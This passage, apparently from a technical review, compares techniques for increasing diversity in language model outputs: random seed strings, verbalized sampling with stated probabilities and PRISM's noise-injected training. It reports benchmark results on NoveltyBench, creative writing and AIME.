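When the probabilities are known in advance, a program can draw the option and tell the model which one to use. The string is more useful when the model has no access to a random number generator, or when it needs to make a random choice in the middle of a task. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent can exploit a predictable player. In 100-game matches against ten strong programs, the model's average score was close to zero with the string, and lower when it was only told to play unpredictably.

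### From known odds to varied ideas

Finding varied ideas is a different problem, because nobody gives the model a list of options or their probabilities. Misaki and Akiba tested this with NoveltyBench, which collects eight answers to each request. A trained classifier counts how many are meaningfully different. A second score, called utility, adds up the quality scores of the answers but counts a repeated answer as zero, and gives each successive answer 20% less weight. These are DeepSeek-R1's results on 100 requests, such as naming a horse or writing a five-sentence story:

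| Method | Different answers out of 8 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, temperature 0.6 | 4.70 | 5.17 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 5.63 | 5.57 |
| Plain prompt, temperature 1.0 | 5.57 | 6.03 |
| Random string supplied by a program | 6.00 | 5.76 |
| Random string written by the model | 6.19 | 5.92 |

The model-written string produced the most variety, but utility was slightly higher with a plain prompt at temperature 1.0. Misaki and Akiba say that the string does not reduce quality, but it may have done so on requests for names. Both methods produced 7.57 different names out of 8, yet utility was 6.62 with the string and 7.75 with the plain prompt. On creative requests, the string scored higher on both variety and utility.

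It also made little difference whether the model wrote the string or was given one. Across 100 requests, the model's own string produced only 0.19 more distinct answers than a supplied one.

DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning helps explain the modest gains. The model usually listed possible answers and used the string to pick one, so the string could not produce an idea missing from the list. On creative requests, it more often wrote a template and used different parts of the string to fill in the details. This allows many more combinations. For example, four details with five options each give 625 possible stories. The string therefore works best for choosing among known options, and helps with new ideas mainly when the model can break the task into several such choices.

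### Answers listed with their probabilities

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the model's ability to describe a distribution. Their standard prompt asks for five responses, each with a probability, and tells the model to sample them from the full distribution. Another version asks only for responses with a probability below 10%, and lowering this limit makes the answers more varied. At five responses per call, a program makes six calls to collect 30 stories. If it needs only one answer, as in a simulated conversation, it can pick one from the list at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

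To explain mode collapse, Zhang and colleagues argue that the people who rate answers for training prefer familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal marks for correctness, raters tended to rate the more predictable one as more helpful. According to the theory, training on such ratings raises the model's original probabilities to a power greater than one. If one joke is twice as likely as another of equal quality, a power of three makes it eight times as likely. A request for one joke then returns the most typical joke, but a request for a distribution of jokes returns the most typical distribution, which can still contain varied jokes.

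Their own measurements suggest that this is only part of the cause. They measured how much poems by the 70-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 differed in meaning at different stages of its training. This diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after training on example answers, and to 10.8% after training on preferences. About 70% of the loss therefore came before the preference training that the theory is about. The method still kept diversity at around 30% in the later stages.

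On three kinds of creative writing, verbalized sampling was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. Human raters, who scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), also compared it with a request for a plain list:

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
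| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) is more critical, reporting that the method does about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers in one list. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain list and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, asking for probabilities raised coverage slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%. Like the human ratings for jokes, these results suggest that a plain list is enough for short answers.

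Zhang and colleagues found that the standard version lowered the quality of the answers, although less so in larger models. Two other versions, in which the model reasons first or produces the list over several turns, raised quality in the larger models. Quality also falls if the model has to write too many answers in one call, which limits how long a user can make the list.

### Noise that selects an answer

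*PRISM* (2026) changes the model instead of the prompt. For creative writing, Xu, Zhu and colleagues started with 10,000 prompts and collected drafts from eight larger models. They discarded poor drafts and kept four varied ones for each prompt. To choose them, a program grouped the drafts by meaning and repeatedly added the draft that covered the most features not yet represented. For example, if the first draft covers features 1, 2 and 3, a draft covering only feature 4 is a better second choice than one covering 1 and 2. This procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

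They then trained the model on these answers while adding noise to its special tokens, which mark the start and end of a text and the boundaries between turns in a chat. The program adds a small random vector to each special token's embedding, the vector that initially represents the token. In one of the models, the random vector is about 38% as long as a typical embedding. The program draws new noise every time, so the same prompt appears in training with different noise and different answers. The noise stays on when people use the model, and is meant to make it commit to a different answer on each call.

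Nothing in the training data links particular noise to a particular answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could ignore the noise, give each of the four answers a probability of 25% and do just as well on the training objective. They observed that trained models did use the noise, but could not derive this from the theory. It is similarly unclear why models use the random strings in seed-conditioning, described earlier. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a more explicit alternative, in which special mode tokens control the variation.

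The choice of special tokens may matter too. Yun, An and colleagues report in *The Price of Format* that the structural tokens in chat templates make a model's outputs more alike, even at high temperatures. Disturbing those tokens might weaken this effect, but neither study tests this.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote 30 stories for each of 100 prompts. Diversity measures differences in meaning, and model judges scored quality out of 100.

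| Version | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.2% | 36.1 |
| Original model with verbalized sampling | 42.1% | 42.3 |
| Trained on randomly chosen answers, no noise | 30.9% | 43.7 |
| Trained on varied answers, no noise | 40.1% | 41.8 |
| Trained as in PRISM, noise switched off in use | 37.7% | 45.4 |
| Full PRISM | 41.4% | 51.0 |

Most of the added diversity seems to come from the choice of training answers. Across two models and two writing tasks, training with the noise scored only 1.2 to 2.1 points higher on diversity than training on the same varied answers without it, but 4.3 to 9.2 points higher on quality. This is surprising for a method designed to select between answers. Perhaps a model writes a better story when the noise commits it to one plot from the start.

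Another of their experiments makes it less certain how much of the diversity came from the noise and how much from the varied answers. With much weaker noise, diversity was only 32.2%, while the version trained without noise scored 40.1%. Very weak noise should have nearly the same effect as no noise, so if both figures are right, weak noise somehow removed most of the benefit of the varied answers.

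Xu and colleagues asked for stories about a woman who finds a letter in her grandmother's attic. Nine of ten stories from the ordinarily trained model had nearly the same plot, ending in a tearful resolution with a long-lost relative. PRISM's ten stories included a family mystery told through letters, a time loop, a thriller and a quiet story about an apology.

### What training adds to prompting

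PRISM and verbalized sampling had similar diversity in all four combinations of model and writing task, but PRISM's quality scores were 5.7 to 8.7 points higher. The comparison favours PRISM because it had learned from the answers of eight larger models. Ordinary training on answers from those models raised quality by 5.7 to 9.1 points on its own. A fairer test would use verbalized sampling with a model that had received this ordinary training, but Xu and colleagues do not report one.

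PRISM also helped on problems with a right answer. With 64 attempts per problem, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with PRISM solved 7 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, compared with 3 after ordinary training and 5 with PRISM's noise switched off. The numbers are small, but a correct solution is more objective evidence of useful variety than a difference in meaning between stories.

The variety may also help in later training. Xu and colleagues trained both models further by rewarding correct programs, then gave them 64 attempts at each problem on two versions of a programming test. The ordinarily trained model solved fewer problems than before this further training in all four comparisons, while the PRISM model solved more in three of them. Most of these changes were only a few problems out of 164, so they are weak evidence that PRISM prevents a loss of variety.

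These gains require far more preparation than writing a prompt. A developer needs several good answers to each of thousands of questions, and has to retrain the model and adjust the noise level for each kind of task. Noise ten times as strong as the best setting reduced story quality from 51.0 to 34.0. The method also needs access to the model's embeddings, and Xu and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Once the model is trained, however, PRISM adds no text to the prompt or the answer, whereas String Seed of Thought makes the model write a string and work through a calculation every time.
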